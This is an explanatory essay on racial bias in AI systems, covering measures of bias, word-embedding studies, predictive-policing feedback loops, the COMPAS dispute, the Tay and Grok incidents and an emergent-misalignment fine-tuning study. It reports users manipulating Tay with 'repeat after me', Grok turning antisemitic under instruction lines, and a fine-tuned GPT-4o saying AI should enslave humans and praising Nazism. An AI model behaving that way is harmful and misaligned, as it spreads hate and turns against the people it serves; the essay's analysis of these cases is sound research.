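# Whether AI Systems Become Racist, and Why Bias in Them Is Hard to Define and Remove

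## What it means to call an AI system racist

Banks, employers and courts use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who receives a loan, an interview or bail, and the public asks chatbots questions every day. These systems learn from human writing and records of human behaviour. Many of those records reflect racial discrimination, and since the mid-2010s researchers, journalists and campaigners have argued that the systems will reproduce it. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recalls that this idea went from fringe to near consensus within a few years.

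In January 2019 the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said of facial recognition software, "If you don't fix the bias, then you're automating the bias." Ryan Saavedra of The Daily Wire, a conservative website, mocked the remark, saying algorithms are "driven by math". Media Matters' *What The Daily Wire gets wrong (and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez gets right)* records the exchange. The two were partly talking about different things. "Algorithm" can mean a piece of arithmetic or a police department's whole procedure for identifying suspects, and "racist" has at least as wide a range of meanings. A more neutral term is "racial bias", which means a difference by race in how a system treats, scores or describes people, whether or not that difference is wrongful.

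### Scoring models and language models

Most of the evidence concerns two kinds of system. The first, a scoring model, estimates how likely an event is, such as a borrower missing payments or the police rearresting a defendant. Its makers collect past cases with known outcomes, and a training procedure searches for the combination of facts, such as income, debts or earlier convictions, that best separates the cases by outcome. The finished model uses these facts about a new person to calculate a score. People choose the cutoff and decide what happens to those who score above it.

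The data an AI system uses need not include race. Columbia Engineering's *Yes, algorithms can be biased. Here's why* says that probably no major US lender uses race in its credit scores, which would be illegal, but that many other things correlate with race. A postcode, for example, correlates with race where neighbourhoods are segregated. Data that carries information about race without naming it is called a proxy.

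A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, produces text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build one in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a huge amount of human writing, much of it from the internet, and learns to predict it. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including a racist tirade. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. Developers train it further on chosen examples, reward answers that human raters prefer, and penalise answers that raters dislike. A company then adds filters, web search and standing instructions around the finished model, and may keep changing all of these after release.

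An auditor of a scoring model can count who scores above the cutoff. A language model is harder to audit because the same model may write a story, rank job applications and give legal advice, and its behavior on one task does not establish how it will behave on another.

### Four claims about racist AI

The mildest claim is that a system inherits racism from its data. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made this claim in 2020, after an image-sharpening program turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a white man. "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased," LeCun wrote, adding that the same program would make everyone look African if it were trained on pictures from Senegal. Stinson (2025) quotes the remark in *Fuck the Algorithm* to dispute it, but it contains the right test, which is to keep the training procedure, change the data, and see whether the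 bias changes too.

Others make a stronger claim about inherited bias. Algernon Austin, a researcher on race and the economy, writes in CounterPunch's *Is AI Born Biased?* that language models are "born biased" and that no set of instructions will fully cure them. The linguist Philip Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, argues that harmful bias follows inevitably from the way developers now design these models. Finding bias in today's models is not enough to show that it is inevitable. For that to be true, every method of removing bias would have to fail on language models of the present kind, and a single thorough success would count heavily against the claim.

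An AI system amplifies bias, in the strict sense, if the racial difference in its output is larger than the one in its data or in the human decisions it replaced. Jennifer Chayes, in *How Machine Learning Advances Will Improve the Fairness of Algorithms*, wrote as a managing director of Microsoft Research that algorithms amplify society's biases because this improves their measured performance. Confirming that requires measuring both differences, because a system that copied biased data exactly would also produce biased output. "Amplification" is also used more loosely. Columbia Engineering's essay warns that people put too much trust in computer output and that a human official "can't make nearly as many errors per second" as an automated system. In this sense, each decision may be no worse than before, so the evidence has to come from how many cases the institution's system handles and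 how often staff overrule it.

A third group of critics says that AI hides racism. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science credits the scholar Ruha Benjamin with the view that bias against racial minorities is often built into technology and masked by talk of progress and efficiency. If so, people should be slower to question a decision from a computer than the same decision from a clerk, which an experiment could check. Racism can also be hidden inside the model itself. Overt bias appears when someone names a race, while covert bias appears when something only implies it, such as a name or a dialect. A model would hide racism in this sense if it gave unobjectionable answers to questions that mentioned Black people but made worse decisions about someone whose writing suggested that they were Black. Birhane's entry suggests that post-training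 on human ratings can produce this pattern by covering racist associations rather than removing them.

The claim that draws the most headlines is that a system turns openly racist after release. The usual examples are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which malicious users corrupted, and Elon Musk's Grok, which produced antisemitic text after a change to its instructions. More recently, Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, reported overtly racist answers from AI Overviews, a feature of Google's search engine. Such answers are easy to recognise, but showing that a system became racist requires a dated record of an acceptable earlier answer to the same question and some account of what changed in the users' input, the instructions, the model or the web pages it draws on. Nothing may have changed, and the tests before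 release may have missed the fault. Results on such tests do not reliably predict what happens in real use, a general weakness that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evaluation gap".

### What the sceptics say

One objection is that calling an AI system racist is a category mistake. In a 2020 article in The Spectator, *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence*, Pedro Domingos, a professor emeritus of computer science, argued that learning algorithms "know nothing about race, gender or socioeconomic status" and can no more be racist than the equation of a straight line. He accepts that data can be biased, but argues that attempts to "debias" an algorithm in practice add a bias in favour of chosen groups and make the algorithm worse at its job. Mind Matters (2019) had already made the philosophical part of this argument, saying that a machine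 has calculations, "not thoughts, intentions, or choices".

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2020), in *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms*, partly agreed with Domingos. He accepted that bias depends on context and that a correction can make things worse, but argued that a neutral formula with biased inputs gives biased results and can "launder" the bias by making it look respectable. Stinson goes further and argues that the data need not be at fault. School boards in the Toronto area sorted online pupils into classes by alphabetical order and then ran short of teachers. Children at the end of the alphabet waited two extra weeks, and the great majority of those whose surnames began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. Every name on the list was correct, so there was no data error to fix. Alphabetical order is harmless at a conference registration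 desk, where everyone gets a badge, but it became discriminatory when the boards used it to ration teachers.

Whether "racist" is the right word for that depends on which theory of racism one accepts. Peterson (2026), in *Racism*, sorts philosophical theories by what they treat as the root of racism. If the root is hateful feeling or a belief that a race is inferior, software is racist only in a derived sense, through the people whose attitudes shaped it, and the objection from Mind Matters is a strong one. Other theories define racism by treatment, so that it occurs when members of one race fare worse and some further condition is met, which excludes bad luck in a fair lottery. Structural theories locate racism in a society's racial hierarchy and require no racist individual. Peterson's example is redlining, in which US lenders refused credit by zip code. Some of the bankers may have followed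 industry custom without thinking about race. A scoring model could play the same role as those bankers, so under treatment and structural theories, its lack of a mind does not settle whether it is racist.

James Woudhuysen raised a different objection in 2017, in *The psychobabble behind the 'AI is racist' claim*. The article criticised a study by three researchers, including Narayanan, that measured which words a program learns to associate with African-American names. Woudhuysen argued that inferring racism from word statistics ignores its roots in the economy, policy and institutions, and so trivialises oppression where it still exists. It also reduces the remedy to better language and regular software updates, in Woudhuysen's view. Woudhuysen also distrusted the study's benchmark, the Implicit Association Test, which infers hidden attitudes from how fast people pair words. The article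 answered "Perhaps" to the question of whether biased AI might become a problem in future.

Part of this argument goes too far. According to the passage that Woudhuysen quotes from the study, researchers should check whether learning a language is enough to pass on a prejudice before they offer an institutional explanation. This sets an order of inquiry and doesn't rule out institutional causes. The rest of the argument has held up, and people whose politics are far from Woudhuysen's now share it. Birhane's entry includes psychologists' warnings against applying implicit association tests to algorithms. Narayanan has come to think that the debate over fair algorithms "misses the mark" because an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely related to what happens to people. He calls a fairness correction to hiring software "a bandage for a bandage" and argues that the deeper problem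 is a broken hiring process.

The free-market Adam Smith Institute's *AI is supposed to be biased* accepts that AI systems inherit human bias but rejects this as a criticism of them. It argues that people want AI to find patterns that hold in the real world. If people are biased, a model that describes them must contain their biases, and a model that learned only from approved opinions would be of little use outside those opinions. The post compares wanting a model cleansed of bias to Soviet economic planning, which worked on paper but needed a new kind of human being to work in practice.

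This argument is hard to dispute for a model meant to describe society. A historian studying how newspapers wrote about immigrants gains nothing from a model that has lost that information. But the argument doesn't excuse a model that exaggerates a prejudice, since such a model describes society inaccurately. It also doesn't extend to decisions. In *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?*, Xiang (2024), who led AI ethics at Sony, distinguishes predicting whom the police will arrest again from deciding whom to refuse bail, which raises a moral question that accuracy does not answer. Xiang adds that even the prediction may reflect society poorly, because training data are themselves an approximation. Arrests, for example, reflect where the police patrol as well as where crime occurs.

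### Four senses of bias

The word "bias" causes much of the confusion. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a review of ten years of research, contrasts two meanings. Statisticians use the word for a systematic distortion in a result, while Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum used it in 1996 for systematic and unfair discrimination by computer systems. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, also separate errors of representation from unequal treatment, and stress that a system can have either without the other. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) distinguishes allocative harm, in which a system distributes resources or opportunities to a group's disadvantage, from representational harm, in which it reinforces a group's subordination. These distinctions give four senses of "bias": statistical error, different treatment, different outcomes and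 demeaning association.

An AI system can produce different outcomes for different racial groups without making systematic errors or treating individuals differently because of their race. Suppose a bank receives loan applications from 100 Black and 100 white people. Its scoring model uses only their finances to estimate each person's risk of missing payments. The Black applicants in this pool have lower incomes on average, and when the bank applies the same cutoff to everyone, it lends to 40 of them and 60 of the white applicants. The estimates prove accurate for both groups, and two people with the same finances get the same decision whatever their race.

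Suppose the bank closes the gap by setting a more lenient cutoff for Black applicants, so that it lends to 50 people in each group. The outcomes now match, and the estimates are as accurate as before. But the bank now treats applicants differently by race, since race can decide between two applicants whose finances are identical.

Error can also occur alone. A model trained on loans made in a recession might overstate everyone's risk by the same amount. If the two groups had the same finances, the bank would turn away good customers of both races equally. Demeaning association can occur without affecting any loan application. For example, when a visitor asks the chatbot on the bank's website for stories about customers who fail to repay, it might keep giving those characters names common among Black Americans.

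Real cases are rarely this clear, mainly because of proxies. If the bank adds postcodes to the model, two people with equal finances may get different answers even though the data doesn't include race. One lawyer could call that hidden different treatment, and another could call it a neutral rule with unequal results. Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, propose judging such a system by its social impact, based on whether its use makes racial inequity worse. Resnik thinks it is a mistake to start by looking for one definition of bias, since any useful system has some bias in the broad sense. People need to specify which differences they count as harmful.

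### Kinds of evidence

Some of the evidence on these claims comes from reasoning about how developers train a model. This reasoning can explain why one should expect a bias, but not how large the bias is or whether post-training has removed it. Other evidence comes from mathematical proofs, which apply more generally, to every system that meets their assumptions. Proofs have shown that some measures of fairness cannot be satisfied at the same time, but they cannot determine which measure should take priority.

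Studies of systems in use come closest to measuring the harm people care about, because they record what happened to actual borrowers, patients or defendants. Many things affect those outcomes, so it can be hard to tell how much of a racial gap the software caused. Controlled experiments avoid this problem. In a paired audit, researchers submit two files that are identical except for a cue to race, so any consistent difference in the decisions must come from the cue. The result applies only to that cue, that task and that version of the model.

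Attempts to remove a bias also work as experiments. If changing the data removes the bias, that strengthens the case that the system inherited it from the data. If the bias disappears when a prompt names race but persists when a dialect implies it, the change has only hidden it. Surveys can show which differences the public considers unfair and whether Black and white respondents agree, but they cannot show that the majority is right.

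## Arguments from how models are trained, and the cases of Tay and Grok

Resnik argues that harmful bias is inevitable in language models because developers pretrain them to predict human writing as closely as possible. What people write depends on what is in their heads, which includes racial stereotypes and misinformation as well as grammar. Resnik thinks it would be "shocking" if a model could predict the writing so well without also capturing much of the thinking behind it. Because pretraining rewards only accurate prediction, he argues that it gives a model no way to tell the stereotypes from the grammar.

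Resnik illustrates this with three statements about nurses, all statistically true in the US today. A nurse is a kind of healthcare worker, which is part of what the word means. A nurse is likely to wear blue clothing at work, which happens to be true, and nobody minds if a system uses it. A nurse is also likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, which also happens to be true, but Resnik considers it wrong in many settings to act on this, for example by assuming that a woman in a dress at a party is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. In the training text, "nurse" occurs near "hospital" more often than near "theater", and in sentences with "she" more often than in sentences with "he". The first pattern comes from the meaning of the word and the second from a society that has steered women into certain jobs, but both enter the training as frequencies. The same reasoning applies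 to the association between a racial group and the crimes that newspapers report about its members.

Models also link words that rarely appear together. *Les Misérables* and the Battle of Thermopylae are seldom mentioned in the same text, but both appear near "outnumbered", which is enough for a model to connect them. Resnik attributes much of the models' power to long chains of such links. These chains also make a stereotype hard to delete from the training text, because many individually harmless sentences may together produce the same association.

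### Measuring stereotypes in word statistics

The best-known evidence that ordinary writing carries racial stereotypes comes from the study that Woudhuysen attacked, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017). It examined GloVe, a program much simpler than a chatbot. GloVe turns each word into a vector, here a list of 300 numbers, based on which other words occur within ten words of it. Words that appear near many of the same words get similar vectors. The researchers used vectors that GloVe's makers had already computed from 840 billion words of web text, so they were testing something already in wide use.

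Their test scores each name by how much closer it lies to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones. Closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. For a name w:

s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over the pleasant words a − average of cos(w, b) over the unpleasant words b

The effect size d then compares the two groups of names:

d = (average s of the white names − average s of the Black names) ÷ standard deviation of s over all the names

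If the two groups have the same average, d is 0, and with groups of equal size it cannot exceed 2. For 32 names common among white Americans and 32 common among Black Americans, tested with 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words, d was 1.41. The researchers then took 16 names per group from a well-known hiring experiment, in which economists had sent employers identical résumés under different names. For these names, d was 1.50 with the same words and 1.28 with a shorter list. Comparing flowers with insects also gave a d of 1.50.

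The Implicit Association Test had produced an effect of 1.17 for race among 26 people. Caliskan and colleagues point out that the "subjects" in their own calculation are words, so the two numbers measure different things and do not show that GloVe was more prejudiced than the people were. Nor does d show that the Black names were close to unpleasant words in absolute terms. It would also be positive if every name were closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, as long as this difference was larger for the white names. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) criticizes many studies of this type for using short word lists and including no neutral words for comparison. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) found the same direction of bias for names with much longer lists, so that finding does not depend on the short lists, but longer lists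 cannot make up for missing neutral words.

In the GloVe vectors, the closeness of 50 occupations to female words also had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women who held those jobs in 2015. The same calculation therefore recovered both accurate employment statistics and a preference for white names, which supports the step in Resnik's argument that looks weakest.

### Whether harmful bias is inevitable

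Caliskan and colleagues first posted their study in August 2016, under a title saying that meanings learned from text "necessarily contain human biases". They dropped "necessarily" from the published title, but they still expect any system that learns enough language to pick up some objectionable associations. They call an association that could lead to harm "stereotyped" and an action taken because of that association "prejudiced", a distinction that the word "inevitable" tends to blur. A model might contain the statistic about nurses and dresses without ever using it to rank a job applicant.

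Resnik's own definition of harmful bias concerns what a system does. He begins with bias in a value-free sense, as the extent to which a system follows its existing leanings and ignores the input in front of it:

bias = 1 ÷ D(P(output | input), P(output))

P(output | input) is the chance of each output given the input, and P(output) is the chance before the system has any input. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Because bias is defined as 1 ÷ D, a system that gives everyone the same answer has infinite bias. For harmful bias, he compares the output given the full input with the output after removing any information it would be wrong to use, such as race. His formula again takes 1 ÷ D, which must be a slip, because it gives the worst score to a model that ignores race. His explanation in words fits D itself,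 which makes harmful bias grow as race makes more difference to the output. With that correction, the definition comes close to what a paired audit measures.

The argument from pretraining therefore gives good reason to expect that a model has absorbed stereotypes, but not that it will act on them, which his definition of harmful bias also requires. To complete the argument, he has to show that post-training cannot reliably stop the model from acting on them.

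He mainly criticises reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard form of post-training on people's ratings. Developers train a second model to predict the ratings, then adjust the first model to score well with it. He thinks this replaces the biases of an enormous number of writers with those of a few raters who follow a company's instructions. Norms also change faster than companies release models. Developers add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, because without it the model can drift into gibberish that happens to earn high scores. He argues that the same penalty keeps the model near a state that contains the stereotypes. He compares the whole effort to squeezing a balloon, which bulges somewhere else.

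Training can still succeed under this penalty. The penalty limits how far the model moves overall, and developers choose how strict it is. A model could change its answers about race a great deal and most of its other answers very little. Experiments are needed to show whether it does. Resnik relies heavily on an experiment in which models described African Americans in flattering terms when asked directly but still judged people harshly by their dialect. That is strong evidence against the methods used on those models, but much weaker evidence that no method could work.

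Resnik asked likely opponents for comments and printed his replies. One reader wanted evidence that biased language models harm people in practice. Resnik searched and consulted experts, but found it "surprisingly difficult" to locate any systematic study, since nearly all the research had been done under laboratory conditions. He answered that regulators hold back a promising drug on laboratory evidence of harm. He met the objection that people are biased too by saying that society has long experience of countering human prejudice, such as the talk about the police that many Black American parents have with their children, and very little experience with prejudice in a language model. Another reader asked how anyone knows that models do not learn to tell acceptable generalisations from unacceptable ones. Resnik conceded that he has no proof, but he thinks the burden of proof falls on those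 who claim that models do learn this, and that a model's answers to direct questions cannot settle it.

That concession matters because human writing also contains objections to stereotypes. To predict an essay on sexism in hospitals, a model needs some ability to tell which generalisations the author will condemn. So the claim that training offers "no basis" for the distinction is too strong. It is safer to say that training doesn't require the model to apply the distinction when it writes a story or ranks an applicant.

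His argument also depends on three features of current practice: one general-purpose model for all users, a vast and largely unselected body of training text, and no evidence about the world apart from text. Resnik accepts that his conclusion may have to change if these do, and he wants developers to change the design by building models that keep a word's standing meaning apart from what people tend to convey with it. The standing meaning of "nurse", for example, does not include gender. Narayanan drew a similar lesson from the GloVe results. He told Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots* that developers should accept that biases are part of language and set explicit rules for what a system may do with them, instead of trying to "sanitize" language. Both proposals assume that a system's design affects whether training on human text leads to harmful behaviour.

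Some readers reject the premise that acting on an accurate generalisation can be wrong. In the comments on *Stochastic parrots extended*, a post about the 2024 draft on the linguistics blog Language Log, Philip Taylor asked how a statistically justified assumption could be inappropriate. If random checks found drugs more often in cars driven by one group, Taylor added, the police should stop that group more often. Resnik replied that a judgement about what is likely is a harder case than a judgement about what is true of an individual. Even if members of a protected group default more often, he argued, a bank should not refuse someone a loan on that basis alone, because it would be disregarding everything else about the applicant. That argument applies only to a bank that looks at nothing but race. If a bank considers income, debts and repayment history and then adds race because it slightly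 improves the prediction, the objection has to be moral or legal.

### Biased labels and proxies

Taylor's example assumes that the police check cars at random. Real police records depend on where officers go, so a model trained on them can be wrong about crime even when every entry is correct. The error is in the label, which is the outcome the model learns to predict. The label is arrests rather than crimes because nobody has a list of the crimes.

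Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 residents, of whom 100 use illegal drugs. The police patrol the first neighbourhood three times as heavily as the second, and arrest 30 people in the first and 10 in the second. A model trained on these arrests will estimate the risk at 3 percent in the first neighbourhood and 1 percent in the second, although drug use is equally common in both. Testing the model against next year's arrests won't reveal the error, because if the patrols stay the same, the arrests will match the predictions.

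The same thing happens wherever people record an outcome unevenly. In 2012 a Boston company released StreetBump, an app that detected potholes from the jolts to drivers' phones. According to Xiang, it undercounted potholes in poorer areas, where fewer people had smartphones. A widely used American health algorithm likewise used the cost of patients' care as a measure of how ill they were.

Deleting the race column doesn't fix this error. If the heavily patrolled neighbourhood is mostly Black, its postcode will act as a proxy for race. If the developer deletes postcodes, the model will rely more on whatever else differs between the neighbourhoods, such as residents' schools or employers. Each deletion also removes some information that has nothing to do with race. And if the developer keeps no record of race, an auditor can't compare the results for Black and white people. A language model's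 training text has no race column to delete. Names, dialects and places indicate race instead, and a developer couldn't remove them all and still have a useful model.

### Two routes to amplification

A system can also amplify a bias it has copied, for example by always giving the most likely answer. Suppose that 60 percent of the surgeons in a model's training stories are white and 40 percent are Black, and that the model has learned these proportions exactly. If a user asks for 100 stories about a surgeon and the system always picks the more likely option, all 100 surgeons will be white.

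The arithmetic also supports Chayes's remark that amplification improves measured performance. Suppose two systems have to guess the race of surgeons in unseen stories of the same kind. A system that always answers "white" will be right 60 percent of the time, while one that answers "white" at random for 60 percent of the surgeons will be right only 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A test that counts correct answers will therefore give a higher score to the system that never answers "Black".

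Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, which can preserve the 60/40 split. But developers can adjust the randomness to favour more likely words, and a setting that squares the odds turns 60/40 into about 69/31. Experiments have found amplification in practice, though the best-known case concerns gender. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites work by Zhao and colleagues in which programs that label photographs showed more gender bias than the photographs they were trained on. Xiang notes that commonly used collections of training photographs show women cooking far more often than men. Whether programs also amplify racial bias would have to be measured separately.

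The other way is for a system's predictions to determine where the next data come from. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this with a mathematical model of a police department with one officer and two areas. An urn of red and black balls, one colour for each area, represents the department's records. Every day the department draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of that colour.

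Suppose crime is equally common in both areas. The urn still does not settle at half and half, because its long-run share is random and depends heavily on the balls that were there at the start. A department that begins with 60 records from one area and 40 from the other will most likely keep splitting its patrols at close to 60/40. It never learns that the areas are the same, because it collects new evidence in proportion to the records it already has. In this case the system preserves the old bias but does not enlarge it.

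When crime rates differ, the department in the urn model eventually sends every patrol to the area with the higher rate. This happens even if the chance of finding a crime is 10 percent in one area and 11 percent in the other. Officers record more crime in the second area both because they go there more often and because they find slightly more on each visit.

Real police departments also receive crime reports from residents, regardless of where officers are patrolling. Ensign and colleagues derive an equation for this case and conclude that reports weaken the feedback without removing it. The size of the effect depends on the crime rates and the weight given to reports. With rates of 10 and 11 percent and equal weight on reports and patrol finds, the equation gives the quieter area 46.4 percent of the patrols, though it has 47.6 percent of the crime. That is a small error compared with losing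 every patrol. But the calculation assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues say there is considerable evidence against this.

The researchers also ran simulations with data from Oakland, California. In one, they compared the two regions with the most recorded incidents, 609 and 379. Estimates of actual drug use would have justified sending 56.7 percent of the police to the first region. When its only data were incidents found on patrol, the urn model assigned all of the police there. The researchers then simulated PredPol, a commercial program that some US police departments used. Its allocations fluctuated wildly from run to run, and it still seemed prone to runaway feedback even when its data included many reports from residents.

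They found a simple repair. If officers spend 90 percent of their time in one area, the department should ignore 90 percent of the incidents they discover there and 10 percent of those they discover in the other area. In the simulations, this brought both the urn and PredPol back to roughly the right split. The repair might fail if the underlying reports are skewed.

Race is not a variable in this model, but it enters through location, as it does with postcodes. According to the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019), Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who supplied the Oakland data, had already shown that PredPol would pick out predominantly Black neighbourhoods as crime hotspots. The chapter describes a similar loop in hiring, where a tool trained on past hires influences the next hires and then learns from them. The employer never finds out how well rejected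 applicants would have worked, so its evidence has the same gap as the police department's. These studies show that a loop can turn a small difference into a large one, but they do not measure how much a loop has skewed patrols in any particular city.

### Tay and Grok

The arguments so far do not explain why a chatbot that gave acceptable answers last week would praise Hitler today. In the two best-known cases, Tay and Grok, the change was in the text the model received after its release.

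In March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter. Within a day it had posted racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, and the company took it offline. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users who had exploited a vulnerability. The company said it had filtered and stress-tested Tay before launch but had overlooked this attack. It did not explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported a common belief that users told Tay to "repeat after me", and that Tay both repeated the phrase that followed and added it to its vocabulary. Some of the posts may therefore have been copies of what a user had just typed, which would be poor evidence of what Tay had learned.

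Microsoft also pointed to XiaoIce, its earlier chatbot in China, which had 40 million users and had not embarrassed the company in this way. This suggests that the users mattered more than the technology, but the two bots also differed in language, platform and country. Tay's designers were partly responsible too. An AI specialist quoted by Fortune (2016) said it would not have been hard to ban certain terms or to have staff check the replies for the first few days.

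Tay tweeted more than 96,000 times before Microsoft suspended the account, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. The screenshots that made Tay famous don't show what share of those tweets were racist, because people saved the worst ones and ignored the rest.

Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, answers people on the social network X. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reports that on July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had updated the system at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before. According to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update accidentally restored a set of old instructions and was live for 16 hours.

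xAI then looked for the lines responsible by running what it called "ablations and experiments", in which engineers typically remove one part at a time and check whether the behaviour stops. Willison (2025) reproduces the result. One line told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. None of them mentions Jews or any race. xAI concluded that together they led Grok to set aside its usual values in order to be engaging, and to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread. Musk's shorter explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

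xAI's own account of the cause is better than any available for Tay, because it dates the change and its end and reports a test of individual lines in the instructions. But it gives no figures on how often the behaviour occurred with and without each line. xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". The update may well have triggered the behaviour, but the model still had to be capable of writing as "MechaHitler" when told to be engaging and blunt. Another company's model might only have turned rude under the same three lines. To test this, researchers would have to give several models the same instructions and threads and count the antisemitic replies. Counting Grok's replies from those 16 hours would also show whether it wrote antisemitic ones in a large share of its conversations or in a few that spread widely.

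### Hateful answers after narrow training

Developers can also accidentally make a model openly racist by giving it a small amount of extra training, known as fine-tuning, on an unrelated subject. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. Every example answer consisted of code with a security flaw, and none of them mentioned the flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as the researchers expected. But when they asked it ordinary questions unrelated to programming, it also said that AI should enslave humans, gave illegal advice and praised Nazi ideology. It gave harmful answers of this kind 20 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for the original GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 percent. The researchers call this emergent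 misalignment.

In their control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, say for a lesson on security. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough, and the researchers suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers is what matters. They saw a similar effect after fine-tuning on number sequences full of figures such as 666 and 911, which a model had written under instructions to be "evil".

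The 20 percent figure covers every kind of harmful answer, so it is not a rate of racism. The answers came from a model that the researchers had deliberately altered, in response to a short list of questions they had selected. *The Monster Inside ChatGPT* (Bownds, 2025) quotes a newspaper article by Cameron Berg and Judd Rosenblatt of the company AE Studio, who altered GPT-4o with only twenty minutes and $10 of credit on OpenAI's developer platform. Their version brought up, unprompted, the idea of killing ethnic groups. A business that fine-tunes a model on its own flawed material could cause similar behavior without testing for it.

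*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the harmful answers to the loss of earlier safety training during narrow fine-tuning. If so, the hateful material came from pretraining, and post-training had only hidden it. This fits Resnik's view well, but it can't fully explain the results. Betley and colleagues repeated the experiment on a model that had only been pretrained, and so had no safety training to lose. It gave harmful answers at a high rate after fine-tuning on insecure code, but not after fine-tuning on secure code. This measurement was rougher because the model answered every question in code, so the researchers had to disguise their questions as parts of a web program.

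Resnik cites an earlier version of this work as proof of how little anyone understands about the effects of adjusting a model. The work also counts against his claim that pretraining leaves a model no basis for telling the acceptable from the unacceptable. The fine-tuning examples contained nothing about Nazis, but insecure code and praise for Hitler are both things people condemn. For training on one to bring out the other, the model must already have linked them. The effect appears without any post-training, so the link probably comes from pretraining. The model's distinction between acceptable and unacceptable may still be crude. It could group Nazi slogans with sabotaged code and yet treat the assumption about the woman in the dress as just another fact about nurses.

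## The COMPAS dispute and the proof that fairness measures conflict

Racism is harder to recognise in a risk score than in a chatbot that praises Hitler, because one person's score doesn't show how the program treats a race. An auditor has to compare many people's scores with what those people later did, and there is more than one reasonable way to do this. In 2016 a news organisation and a software company compared the same records in different ways and reached opposite conclusions about whether a program called COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Researchers soon proved that no score of realistic accuracy could have satisfied both sides.

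COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. Its maker, Northpointe, since renamed equivant, did not publish the calculation, but the news organisation ProPublica reported that the scores came from 137 questions, which defendants answered or staff filled in from criminal records. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says that the risk score leaves out most of these questions. The company labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

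### The same table read in two directions

ProPublica's reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people it had assessed before trial and searched the county's criminal records for their later offenses, matching people by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, just under 4 percent of the matches were wrong. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, not counting traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court date. For the main comparison, the reporters treated every medium or high score as a flag for likely reoffending.

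| | Low score | Flagged (medium or high) |
|---|---|---|
| Black, did not reoffend | 990 | 805 |
| Black, reoffended | 532 | 1,369 |
| White, did not reoffend | 1,139 | 349 |
| White, reoffended | 461 | 505 |

ProPublica read this table along the rows. COMPAS had flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, or 45 percent, and 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend, or 23 percent. These shares are the false positive rates. The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the program failed to flag, was 28 percent for Black defendants and 48 percent for white defendants. The program's mistakes therefore tended to count against Black defendants and in favour of white ones. After adjusting for age, sex, criminal history, the seriousness of the charge and later reoffending, the reporters found that Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to get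 a medium or high score.

Northpointe, later renamed equivant, used the table to compare how often flagged defendants of each race reoffended. The rate was 63 percent for the 2,174 flagged Black defendants and 59 percent for the 854 flagged white defendants, so a flag meant roughly the same thing for both races. The company's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. The company also complained that the reporters had ignored the difference in base rates, the share of each group that reoffended (51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants). It objected to their counting medium scores as flags, too. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that the gap was wider when only high scores counted, with Black defendants who did not reoffend three times as likely as their white counterparts to be flagged.

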